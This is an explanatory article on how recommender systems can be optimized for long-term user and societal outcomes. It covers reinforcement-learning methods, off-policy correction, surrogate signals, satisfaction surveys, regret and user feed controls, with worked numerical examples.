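# Optimizing recommender systems for long-term outcomes for users and society

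## What does it mean for a recommender to optimize for the long term?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos on YouTube's home page, the posts in a Facebook feed, or the next song on a music service. Most of these systems rank items by how the user will probably respond right away, such as by clicking or watching for a few minutes. Optimizing for the long term means choosing items by their effects over weeks, months or years. This is harder to define, because somebody has to decide which effects count, and harder to do, because the effects arrive late and are difficult to separate from other influences in a person's life.

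*Building human values into recommender systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2024) lists optimizing for long-term outcomes as one of the field's open problems, which the group had described in the same terms in a 2022 preprint. The paper's 22 authors came from universities, civil society and companies such as Google, Meta and Spotify, so their view is a fair guide to how people who build recommenders see the problem.

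### From predictions to a ranking

A large platform has too many items to evaluate each one for every user, so it selects what to show in stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. On Facebook, a lightweight model keeps about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026. Further models predict how the user will respond to each candidate, a formula combines the predictions into one score, and the system orders the candidates by score. A last pass often rearranges the list so that no single topic or author fills it.

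X publishes the formula for its For You feed. In the version of May 2026, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

X scores a post by multiplying the predicted probability of each user action by a weight and adding the results. Liking, reposting and sharing have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. People choose these weights, and their choices affect which posts rank higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose one invented post has a 2 percent chance of a reply, 5 percent of a repost and 10 percent of a like, and another has chances of 0.5, 10 and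 20 percent. Under the 2023 weights, the first post scores 0.37 and the second about 0.27. If only the reply weight changes, to 5.0, the second post scores higher, 0.225 to 0.20, even though the user and the posts are the same.

People in the industry call this optimizing for engagement. Stray and colleagues define engagement as users' behaviour during ordinary use of a platform that somebody thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. Clicks, watch time, likes and shares are examples. These behaviours may not correlate well with value, and platforms also use other signals, such as the credibility of a source, partly because engagement alone is a poor guide.

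Each of X's fifteen actions is something the user does in response to the post on the screen. Following the author has lasting consequences, but the sum counts it only as an immediate act. No term represents whether the user will still open the app months later, or will be glad to have done so. Stray and colleagues call a recommender myopic if it ranks only by predicted immediate responses in this way. A recommender can use years of a person's history and still be myopic, because the term refers only to ignoring what happens after each item is shown. X's model uses a long history of what the user liked, replied to and shared, and YouTube has used models that track a user's changing interests from one video to the next.

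### The problem as Stray and colleagues state it

Platforms rely on people to manage long-term outcomes. Product teams watch slower measures, typically purchases, subscriptions and retention (whether and how often users come back), and adjust the ranking when those measures worsen. A team might change a weight, try the new version on a small share of users, and release it if the slower measures don't worsen.

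The problem with human management, Stray and colleagues write, is that it will "always" optimize for aggregated outcomes. Suppose a change raises the monthly return rate by one percentage point for nine users in ten and lowers it by five points for the tenth. The average rises by 0.4 points, so the team releases the change to everyone. An algorithm could in principle give the new version only to the nine who benefit. "Always" is a little strong, since a team can treat teenagers differently from adults or new users differently from long-time ones, but no team can tune a feed by hand for each of a billion people.

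The algorithm has to identify which user is the tenth, but it cannot show the same person both versions of the feed for six months and compare the results. Stray and colleagues therefore say that this kind of personal optimization may require cheap and accurate proxies for each individual's outcomes. A product team can use a proxy that is right on average, but the algorithm needs one that captures the differences between people, because its whole advantage over the product team comes from responding to those differences.

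They also estimate that users may need three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender, so a system might have to plan that far ahead. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude. One of the two works they cite for it, *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), takes its evidence from two earlier sets of measurements at Google. The research behind *Focus on the Long-Term* tracked how Google search users learn to notice or ignore ads depending on the quality of the ads they have seen before, and their clicking kept changing for months. On YouTube, engagement drifted about as slowly after engineers made the recommendations more diverse. Both results are averages over many users, and one of them is about advertising. Mladenov and colleagues caution that smooth average curves can hide much more erratic changes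 in individual users.

The judgment that "most recommenders are myopic" dates from 2022, and practice has changed since. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2024) describes a system running on YouTube that uses short-term predictions to build a list meant to maximize long-term satisfaction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026), a paper from Pinterest, reports that the industry's objectives have shifted over the past few years from short-term signals towards retention. Pinterest now trains several of its own ranking systems to improve retention. However, X's published formula still adds up immediate responses, and most of the predictions that Meta lists for the Facebook feed are also about immediate responses, such as whether the user will scroll past, open a story in full screen, or follow a link.

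### Long-term value

Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains a system on the results of a whole sequence of choices, supplies the vocabulary for saying what a non-myopic recommender does. The state is whatever matters about the user at a given moment: past behaviour, the time of day, how satisfied or bored the person is. Some of this shows in the data, and some of it, like satisfaction, the system can only infer. An action is a recommendation. A policy is the rule by which the recommender picks actions, given what it knows of the state. Each action brings a reward, which is the number that training tries to make large, and leaves the user in a new state that may depend on the action. Finally, the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a reward counts for every step of delay. The long-term value of a policy is the expected value of

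r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0 only the first term survives, and the system is myopic. With γ = 1 a reward next year counts as much as a reward today.

In a hypothetical application of the formula, a video service chooses between two feeds and uses minutes watched as the reward. Feed A yields 12 minutes a day and keeps a user for the next day with probability 0.90. Feed B yields 10 minutes a day and keeps the user with probability 0.92. A user who leaves never returns.

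A myopic system compares 12 minutes on the first day for feed A with 10 for feed B and picks A. A system with a long horizon adds up the expected minutes over all days. On feed A, a user is still there on the second day with probability 0.90, on the third with probability 0.81, and so on, so the expected total is 12 × (1 + 0.90 + 0.81 + …) = 12/0.10 = 120 minutes. On feed B, a user leaves with probability 0.08 each day, so the expected total is 10/0.08 = 125 minutes, and the long-horizon system picks B.

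Feed B's total is only 4 percent higher, and an error of half a percentage point in measuring retention could reverse the decision. If B kept users with probability 0.915 instead of 0.92, its total would fall to about 118 minutes and A would be the better choice. Feed A also stays ahead in total minutes from a user's first day through day 30, so an ordinary experiment that compared minutes after a month would not reveal B's advantage, and the team would release the wrong feed.

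If γ is now 0.9 per day, each successive day's minutes are discounted by a further tenth. The totals become 12/(1 − 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 63 for A and 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.92) ≈ 58 for B, so A again has the higher total. B has the higher total only when γ is above roughly 0.98. Two engineers who agree on every fact about these feeds could therefore choose different ones because they discount future minutes at different rates.

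Planning over the estimated three to six months therefore requires a discount factor close to 1. At γ = 0.9 a day, a minute of watching 90 days from now counts for less than a ten-thousandth as much as a minute today. Such a system formally plans ahead, but it gives almost no weight to effects that take a season to appear. If each step is a single recommendation instead of a day, the discount factor must be even closer to 1. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a policy can keep influencing a user's state over as many as 10,000 to 100,000 steps, which requires a γ of about 0.9999 or higher.

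The feeds in the two-feed example only keep or lose users, but a real feed can also change how people respond to the next item. Mladenov and colleagues built a small model of this with two kinds of item. "Chocolate" gets more immediate engagement but slowly lowers the user's satisfaction with the service, while "kale" gets less engagement but slowly raises satisfaction. Satisfaction, a number between 0 and 1 that the recommender cannot observe, multiplies the engagement that either item receives. The best policy is to serve kale while satisfaction is low and chocolate once it passes a certain level. However, the difference in long-term value between the two choices was small at every level of satisfaction, and when the researchers added noise to the system's estimate of satisfaction, the two became almost impossible to tell apart over much of the range. The model is deliberately simple, but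 it shows why a better policy can exist and still be very hard to find.

### Horizon and target

In the chocolate-and-kale model, the reward is engagement, so the policy serves kale only because satisfied users engage more later. The myopic and long-horizon systems in the two-feed example also both measure reward in minutes.

The phrase "optimizing for the long term" conflates two choices: how far ahead to count outcomes (the horizon) and which outcomes to count (the target). An engineer can change either one without changing the other.

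We can see what each does alone by adding a third hypothetical feed, C, to the service. Feed C yields 11 minutes a day and keeps users with probability 0.95, because it relies on streaks and alerts that they would rather not have but find hard to ignore. We also assume that users could report each evening how many of their minutes were well spent.

| Feed | Minutes today | Chance of return | Total minutes | Well-spent minutes today | Total well-spent minutes |
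|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.90 | 120 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 0.92 | 125 | 6 | 75 |
| C | 11 | 0.95 | 220 | 1 | 20 |

A myopic system that counts minutes picks A. With a longer horizon, it picks C, which gives each user 100 more minutes in total than A but 10 fewer well-spent minutes. A myopic system that counts only well-spent minutes picks B. The numbers are contrived to show that lengthening the horizon and changing the target can lead to different choices. If A and B were the only options, a long-horizon system that counts minutes would pick B, which users value more. This is the hopeful case for optimizing retention, since people tend to leave services that waste their time. Knowing whether real platforms are more like the two-feed example or the three-feed one requires evidence from those platforms, not just the formula for long-term value.

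The research literature uses "long-term" for different combinations of horizon and target. *RecoMind* (2025) aims for long-term engagement, but each training episode ends when the user leaves the platform, so the horizon is a single visit. Wang and colleagues write Pinterest's ideal objective as a discounted sum in which the reward is 1 if the user comes back within a set period and 0 otherwise. This objective has a longer horizon and targets return visits, though they go on to replace the reward with earlier signals because returns are too rare and too late to learn from directly. *CALMRec* (2026) aims for discounted satisfaction, which it explicitly does not equate with a click. But it still builds the reward from observable outcomes, in a log that records clicks, viewing time, saves, purchases and returns, so it infers satisfaction from behaviour. Asking users directly, or aiming at their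 well-being, would change the target again.

A longer horizon can also cause harm, because once later rewards count, a policy can score higher by changing what its users want. A purely myopic objective does not reward such changes. But planning has uses that no change of target could replace. A good course of study, for example, depends on the order of its exercises, and choosing each one for its immediate appeal would make a bad course. Stray and colleagues cite an educational system in which an RL recommender scheduled the material, and students learned faster and completed more courses than with a fixed linear order. They consider it a promising exception and note that most uses of RL in recommenders have pursued engagement over a longer period.

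## How can a recommender learn from outcomes that take months to appear?

In 2019 two groups at Google published accounts of reinforcement-learning recommenders that ran on YouTube. Each system removed an obstacle to planning over any length of time, though neither planned over months. One obstacle was the enormous number of lists a recommender can show, and the other was that a recommender's training data come from older recommenders.

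### Planning over whole lists

A home page shows a list of videos, so the action, in RL terms, is the list. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 10 videos from 500 candidates, even ignoring their order, and a system that treats each list as a separate action has to learn the value of each one separately. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoided this with a method they called SlateQ. They assumed that the user picks at most one item from a list, and that only the picked item affects the reward and what the user does later. The long-term value of showing list A to a user in state s is then

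Q(s,A) = Σ P(i|s,A) · Q(s,i)

where P(i|s,A) is the probability that the user picks item i from the list, and Q(s,i) is the long-term value once the user has picked it. Picking nothing counts as one of the items. The system now needs one value per item instead of one per list, and large platforms already have models that predict picks.

Suppose a user shown a list of two videos picks a prank video with probability 0.3, the first episode of a series with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.6. Picking the prank leads to 12 minutes of watching over the following days, picking the episode leads to 60, and picking nothing leads to 5. The expected watch time for the list is 0.3 × 12 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.6 × 5 = 12.6 minutes. Replacing the episode with a second prank as attractive as the first makes a pick more likely but lowers the expected watch time to 9.2 minutes. A myopic system would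 still choose the two pranks if every pick gave the same ten minutes of watching today.

SlateQ learns these item values without waiting for a user's whole history. After a user picks an item, SlateQ trains that item's value toward the immediate engagement plus the discounted value it currently estimates for the list on the user's next visit. With repeated training, the values of earlier recommendations come to reflect what happens on later visits.

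SlateQ's assumption that a user picks at most one item from each list suits YouTube, where people watch one video at a time and returning to the list counts as a new choice. Its assumption that unpicked items don't affect the user fits less well, since a thumbnail can make someone curious even if they don't click it. In a simulation with 20 items and lists of three, SlateQ beat random recommendations by 6.3 percent, while a system that learned a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible lists beat random recommendations by 2.2 percent.

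In the live test, Ie and colleagues gave a small share of YouTube's users a home page ranked by estimated long-term engagement instead of predicted immediate engagement. Over three weeks, these users' sessions had significantly more engagement time. The researchers plotted this gain but did not state its size. It is unclear how far ahead the system planned. Ie and colleagues capped each user's history at an undisclosed number of days, whereas Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, understood the system to plan over a single viewing session. In either case, the reported gain is in the length of sessions and does not show whether anyone kept using YouTube for longer.

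### Learning from the logs of older recommenders

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the models that propose candidate videos before YouTube's ranking stage. The model's policy π(a|s) gives each of millions of videos a probability of being selected for a user in state s. REINFORCE, an RL algorithm from 1992, raises the probability of actions that preceded high total reward. It assumes that the policy being trained chose those actions, but YouTube's logs record the choices of a mixture of older recommenders.

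Chen and colleagues showed how much damage this can do in a small simulation. It had ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and logs in which the worst item appeared ten times as often as the best. Uncorrected training settles on probabilities proportional to each item's reward times its frequency in the logs. The best item therefore has a probability of 10/220, or 4.5 percent, the same as the worst.

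The remedy is to multiply each logged example by

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where β(a|s) is the probability that the older recommenders would have chosen that video for that user. If the new policy would choose a video with probability 0.02 and the old mixture chose it with probability 0.005, the example counts four times. With this weighting, which researchers call off-policy correction, the simulated policy settled on the best item.

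The correction is approximate in practice. A different recommendation now leads to different recommendations later, so the exact weight also includes the ratios for all the later steps. The product of many ratios can be very large or close to zero, which makes training unstable. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current action and capped it at about 20. They also had to estimate β from the logs, because some of the logged recommendations came from recommenders they did not control.

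In live tests, off-policy correction raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53 percent, with no significant change in watch time. Chen and colleagues took the extra views as a sign of greater enjoyment, but they could equally mean that people gave up on videos sooner. A further adjustment for YouTube showing many videos at once raised watch time by 0.85 percent. The reward covered only the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, so these results don't measure retention.

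### What to use in place of a late outcome

Becoming a regular visitor to a platform can take months. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a large Google platform. Five months later, only about 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors. Among those who did so within a longer, 40-week window, the median time was 14 weeks. A recommender that waited for this outcome would get few positive examples, months late, with little indication of which recommendations had helped.

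The researchers therefore looked for a surrogate, an early and frequent signal to use in place of the late, rare outcome. They tested several kinds of behaviour. Diversity measured how widely a user's viewing spread over 10,000 topic clusters. Repeat consumption was the share of views that went to items the user had already seen, and high-quality consumption was the share that passed a threshold of completion or viewing time. Persistent topics were those a user came back to more than a set number of times. Revisit time was the average gap between visits to a page, such as the home page, counting only visits with a high-quality view.

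Several of these changed substantially in people who became frequent visitors. Their share of persistent topics, for example, rose from 15 to 47 percent. But someone who visits more often has more chances to return to a topic, so the change could be a result of frequent visiting. The Google team therefore used only behaviour from the first four weeks to predict who would be a frequent visitor at the end of the five months. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Given one user who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, it gave the first a higher score 69 percent of the time. Among users who had consumed similar numbers of items at the start, that figure fell to between 57 and 63 percent, so part of the model's predictive power came from how active people already were.

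Two signals ranked near the top in most of these groups, and the team put both into the reward of a REINFORCE recommender, in separate experiments. One was diversity, measured as entropy:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a user's recent views in topic i. Viewing split evenly over two topics has an entropy of 0.69, and over five topics 1.61. The system multiplied the usual reward for a view by exp(5 × the change in D), so a view that raised entropy by 0.02 earned about 10 percent more. The other signal was the time between visits to the home page. If the user came back to the home page for a high-quality view within a set time, the reward for the earlier view was multiplied by 11.

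Both versions did better than the same recommender without the surrogate. The diversity reward improved a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and these gains grew during the experiment. The home-page reward increased how often people visited, mostly among infrequent users. Wang and colleagues at Google plotted the gains without stating percentages. Unlike the 2019 results, these concern retention. The diversity result is the more informative test of the surrogate approach, because the home-page signal is close to an early measurement of visiting frequency.

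### When a surrogate fails

Surrogates can also stand in for late outcomes when a company compares two versions of a recommender. The economist Susan Athey and three colleagues described a way to combine several surrogates into a single "surrogate index". An analyst first uses old data to predict the long-term outcome from early signals, then runs a short experiment and compares the average prediction for the two versions.

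The method assumes surrogacy, which means that a change to the recommender affects the long-term outcome only through the early signals. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) writes this as r ⊥ a | x, s. Once we know a user's characteristics x and early signals s, the recommendation a gives no further information about the long-term outcome r. In the paper's example, clickbait can raise clicks now but reduce engagement later. If clicks are the only early signal, an index built from older, less misleading headlines will score clickbait as an improvement.

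A signal can also predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose half of a service's users watch videos on many topics, and 60 percent of them still use the service six months later, compared with 40 percent of the other users, so overall retention is 50 percent. A new policy recommends more topics and raises the share of many-topic users to 70 percent. A forecast based on this signal then puts retention at 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent. But if curious people both explore more and stay longer, and variety itself has no effect, retention will stay at 50 percent. If the unfamiliar videos drive some people away, retention will fall even as the forecast rises. Training on the signal makes this problem worse than just measuring it, because the system will adopt any way of raising the signal, including ways that never occurred in the old data.

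A randomized live test that measures retention directly would expose the mistake, because both groups contain the same mix of curious and incurious people. Google's live results are therefore better evidence than its random forest. But a live test covers only the weeks it runs and validates only one change to one system, and a later policy may raise the same signal in a different way.

An ordinary live test also misses effects that reach users through the shared pool of content. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a Google short-video platform that reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. Showing these videos reduces engagement somewhat at first, but it helps the platform find good videos that everyone can enjoy later, including users in the control group. A test that divided only the users would measure the lost engagement but miss this benefit,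 so the researchers also divided the videos between the versions with and without reserved slots. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos reached high levels of positive interaction in the version with reserved slots.

Saito and colleagues tried to relax the surrogacy assumption by splitting the expected long-term outcome into a part that early signals can predict and a remainder that depends on the recommended item. Surrogacy would make this remainder zero. On data from live tests at a music streaming service, their method estimated long-term outcomes more accurately than the existing practical alternatives.

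### Updating a forecast as outcomes arrive

Spotify took a different approach and kept the late outcome as the target. Maystre and colleagues reasoned that podcast recommendations matter mainly when they help a listener form a habit with a particular show, and that this is much easier to measure than the effect of one recommendation on everything a person later does in the app. Their system scored a show that the listener had not yet tried as

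score = (probability of trying the show) × (expected days of listening over the next 60 days, if tried)

If one listener in ten tries a show and those who try it play it on 3 days, the show scores 0.3, while a show that one in twenty try and then play on 10 days scores 0.5 and ranks higher. In one live test, listening time attributable to recommendations rose by 81 percent over 60 days for the affected users.

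The system had to wait 60 days to measure how well a new show kept its listeners, and until then it gave every new show the same default estimate. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that removed most of this wait by learning from each day's listening as it came in. The algorithm is a bandit, which means it repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose.

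For each show, the algorithm estimates average listening on each of the 60 days, along with the uncertainty of those estimates. It bases its initial estimates on the complete records of older shows, using them to measure how strongly listening in the first days correlates with listening two months later. As each new day of data arrives, it updates the whole 60-day forecast using Bayes' rule.

In a simplified version with one number, suppose past shows suggest that a new one will get 5 days of listening per person, with a standard deviation of 3. The first week's data point to 11 days, also with a standard deviation of 3. The two sources are equally precise, so the updated forecast is halfway between them, at 8 days. If more data still point to 11 days but with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast moves to 10.4. If the show's early popularity fades, later data pull the forecast back down.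 The real outcome gradually replaces the prediction, a correction that a surrogate index gets only if somebody refits it.

The early forecasts still depend on new shows behaving like old ones. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the algorithm's starting belief with an uninformative one, and it did about as badly as an algorithm that waited the full 60 days. With the original starting belief, it did nearly as well as a hypothetical algorithm that received every outcome immediately. An algorithm that evaluated shows only by whether listeners came back the next day kept making serious mistakes.

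The live test covered a shelf of podcast suggestions on Spotify's home page and ran for two months, with hundreds of millions of users. The control group used the earlier system of Maystre and colleagues, so the test isolates the benefit of using partial outcomes. For recently released shows, days and minutes of listening over 60 days both rose by more than 50 percent per recommendation seen. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7 percent and minutes by more than 10 percent, even though people tried slightly fewer new shows. The tested version ranked shows by their average forecast and did not deliberately experiment with uncertain ones, so the result supports the forecasting method but does not test the bandit's exploration strategy.

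These effects are large, and the outcome does span two months. But it measures retention to a single show, and a listener who adopts one podcast may drop another. Maystre and colleagues did report significant improvements across the whole app in a larger experiment with the earlier system.

### Two papers from July 2026

Researchers are still developing the REINFORCE approach. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) applied it to a public dataset of five billion music interactions. Their reward for each track is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the fraction played, and the system maximizes the total over one unbroken run of recommended tracks. The discount factor is 0.9 per track, so a like 20 tracks later counts about an eighth as much as a like now.

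The researchers restored some of the later ratios that Chen and colleagues had dropped, multiplying up to ten of them. By their preferred estimate, the resulting policy earned 2 percent more reward per session than a model trained to predict tracks that people like or play to the end. Using ten ratios instead of one accounted for a little under half of that gain. These results come from old logs and a model that predicts how listeners would respond, with no live test. Such estimates can be far off. By another standard estimate in the paper, every tested policy earned more than twice the reward that listeners' sessions actually produced. The work does not address retention.

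Wang and colleagues at Pinterest did measure retention. Much like Google, they first looked for early behaviour that predicts when occasional users will become regular ones. After they allowed for how many items each person had seen, deep engagement across categories still predicted better outcomes, but light engagement across many categories predicted worse ones. Without that adjustment, sampling many kinds of content had looked like a good sign. A general instruction to "increase diversity" could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

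Pinterest turned the promising signals into rewards called downstream rewards. If someone opens an image and later in the session saves, downloads or takes a screenshot of others, the first image gets part of the credit, with less for actions further away. The ranking model learns to predict this credit and adds it to its usual predictions of immediate responses. This is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require RL methods such as SlateQ or REINFORCE. The reward for deeper engagement only covers actions within the session, but the tests ran for three to four weeks and counted how many people were active each week. The change to the home feed raised that number by about 0.1 percent, and a similar change to notifications raised it by 0.11 percent.

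Another reward penalized images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's average results improved, but over a longer period retention worsened among less regular users. For them, a view of just over half a second often led to something useful, so the reward was penalizing images they wanted. The team lowered the threshold for these users to half a second and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups.

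## Which long-term outcomes should count, for users and for society?

The early signals that Google and Pinterest reward are proxies for retention. Retention is an attractive target because a platform can count every user's return visits without a survey, and because a subscription service loses income when people stop coming back. Return visits are also some evidence of value, since someone who keeps using a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, as Jonathan Stray argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*.

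But habit also brings people back, and so does the fact that all their friends are there. Economists have run experiments on both.

### Habit and the cost of leaving alone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, temporarily rewarded people for using social media less. Their use stayed lower after the rewards ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially. Someone who already used these apps exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit. According to their later policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, the 2020 experiment included about 2,000 American adults and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

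They estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31 percent of use. The figure comes from fitting an economic model to the experiment's results, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment did not change the recommenders, so we don't know how much of that 31 percent a different feed would remove. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a system that maximizes visits gets a substantial part of its reward from visits that people would rather not make.

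Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied the second reason for returning. They asked US college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. The students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of TikTok while everyone else kept using it, according to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*. But TikTok's users would also pay an average of $24 to get rid of it for everyone, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which reported on the 2024 version of the study. These answers are consistent because a student who quits alone misses what everyone else is talking about, which wouldn't happen if the whole campus quit.

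A retention metric records only that a student came back. People can leave a podcast app without losing touch with anyone, so the trap of staying on an app to keep in touch probably matters less there.

### Asking people if they were satisfied

Platforms can also ask users what they thought of an item, since someone can watch a misleading video to the end and feel cheated. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a 2025 Google paper by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, describes a recommender whose reward includes users' answers. The platform asks users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale of one to five. The researchers compared more than two million of these ratings with how much of each item the person had finished. Higher-rated items had a higher median completion, but people who finished the same share of an item often gave very different ratings.

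Users answer only about 2 percent of the surveys, so the platform gets one rating for thousands of interactions. The Google team trained a model to predict the missing ratings. They started with a REINFORCE recommender like the one Chen and colleagues built for YouTube and added a second output, or head, to its neural network. The first head picks items, and the second predicts the probability that a user would rate a given item four or five.

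Both heads share the network's lower layers, which summarize the user's history and each item. The plentiful viewing data train these layers. The ratings train only the second head, so a small, noisy data set cannot interfere with the part that picks items. Most ratings are high, perhaps because people prefer to rate things they enjoyed, so a model could learn to predict that everyone likes everything. To prevent this, the team gave low ratings three to five times the normal weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real proportions of high and low ratings.

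On ratings held back for testing, information about the user alone predicted satisfaction as accurately as information about the item alone. One likely reason is that some people rate nearly everything highly. Knowing that a person rates this way doesn't help to choose between two videos for them. Predictions improved when the model used both user and item information.

The predicted probability of satisfaction, p, enters the reward like this:

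reward = engagement × p, if p is above 0.75

reward = 0, otherwise

If engagement is minutes watched, a 10-minute view with p = 0.9 scores 9, while a 20-minute view with p = 0.7 scores 0 because 0.7 is below the threshold. Without the threshold, the second view would score higher, at 14. The threshold also mattered in practice. When the team multiplied engagement by p without a threshold, unsatisfying engagement fell, but satisfying engagement did not rise significantly.

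The live test ran for over a month and compared the recommender with one of the same kind that was rewarded only for engagement. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent. Both figures rely on satisfaction predicted by a different model from the one used in the reward. In actual survey answers, the highest ratings rose by 0.48 percent and ratings of one or two fell by 1.89 percent. Dislikes fell by 1.11 percent and dismissals by 3.03 percent, although the satisfaction model had not been trained on either. The changes are small, but both recommenders only proposed candidates to a separate ranking model, which limited their influence on what people saw. The paper gives no result for retention.

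*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing. The one-tap question can appear once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. It appears on about 0.5 percent of views and gets a response less than 2 percent of the time, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. Kuaishou trains a separate part of its ranking model on the answers and uses that part to push the main model toward ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, rather than multiplying predicted ratings into a reward.

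In a seven-day test in two settings on the platform, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, watch time by about 0.5 percent, and a seven-day measure of retention by 0.04 percent. Li and colleagues interpret the gains as sustained value for users, but a week-long test cannot establish that.

A rating given during or soon after viewing is still a short-term signal. Li and colleagues write that their question captures the immediate experience of the current video, unlike questions about lasting interests or values. Someone can honestly rate forty short videos as satisfying and still wish they had gone to bed after the fifth. Planning ahead doesn't fix this if the system adds up ratings, because forty good ratings still produce a high total. The system could also raise future ratings by changing what the user likes.

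### Long-term user value and regret

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy institute at Georgetown University, proposes a target that would count such an evening as a failure. Its *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines the target as the preferences and aspirations people have when they think deliberately and look ahead. It describes users' own settings as the most robust evidence of these, but only a fraction of people use them. Otherwise, a platform can look at which accounts people chose to follow, or survey some users and predict how the rest would have answered. It could also ask a small group of users to deliberate at length and apply their conclusions to everyone.

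The institute does not accept engagement as sufficient evidence of long-term value. It requires predictions to rest on wishes that users, or a representative group of them, have expressed, so retention counts only if something like a survey supports it. Google's second head predicts survey answers, as the institute suggests, but the answers concern a single item, not what the person wants over the long run.

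The institute also recommends outside surveys of regret. It argues that a platform's design is failing users if meaningful numbers of them regret their time there or report losing self-control, but it does not say how many is meaningful. Conflict with other goals is common. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of sessions conflict with another important goal. But a conflict doesn't show that the time was wasted, since even reading a good novel can conflict with doing the laundry.

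Regret surveys work better as a check on a recommender than as a reward for training it. They can show that a user regrets an evening spent watching forty videos, which ratings of single videos miss, but not which of those videos the recommender should have left out. Stated aspirations can also mislead, since people may ask for documentaries and never watch one.

### When instructions and behaviour conflict

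Platforms have made it easier for users to express such wishes. In 2022, Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which temporarily changed the ranking score of a post and others like it (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022). Since October 13, 2026, users have been able to tell Facebook in their own words what they want to see, and their recommendations change immediately (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The app may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested".

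Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next. Meta combines instructions with its existing signals, so users can't tell when an instruction might stop working. Suppose someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one for eight minutes during an earthquake. A model trained on behaviour will count this as interest. The person may have changed their mind, or this may be the kind of lapse the instruction was supposed to prevent. The self-imposed screen limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggest that people sometimes want to restrain their future selves, and an instruction that stops working at the first lapse can't help them do so.

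An instruction that lasts forever would also be a mistake, because people's interests change. Threads, another Meta platform, lets users make requests in a public post that begins "Dear Algo" (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Each request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Three days is long enough for a live basketball game but too short for someone trying to stop watching diet videos. Trattner would let the user choose between seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause would hold for its full term unless the user deliberately changed it, while a request to see less could adapt to later behaviour.

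Outsiders could test whether an excluded topic comes back early. Asking users whether they like the controls would not be enough. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites evidence that placebo controls can raise satisfaction without improving anything, and that people may not notice even large effects of real controls.

### Outcomes for society

A person might ask for nothing but angry partisan news, enjoy it for years and never regret it. This would satisfy every target discussed so far but might still harm other people. Much of the research on this kind of harm measures affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the opposing one. Clicks and watch time don't measure this gap. Public knowledge is also hard to measure from one person's data, because people who never open a news story may hear about it from a friend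 who did.

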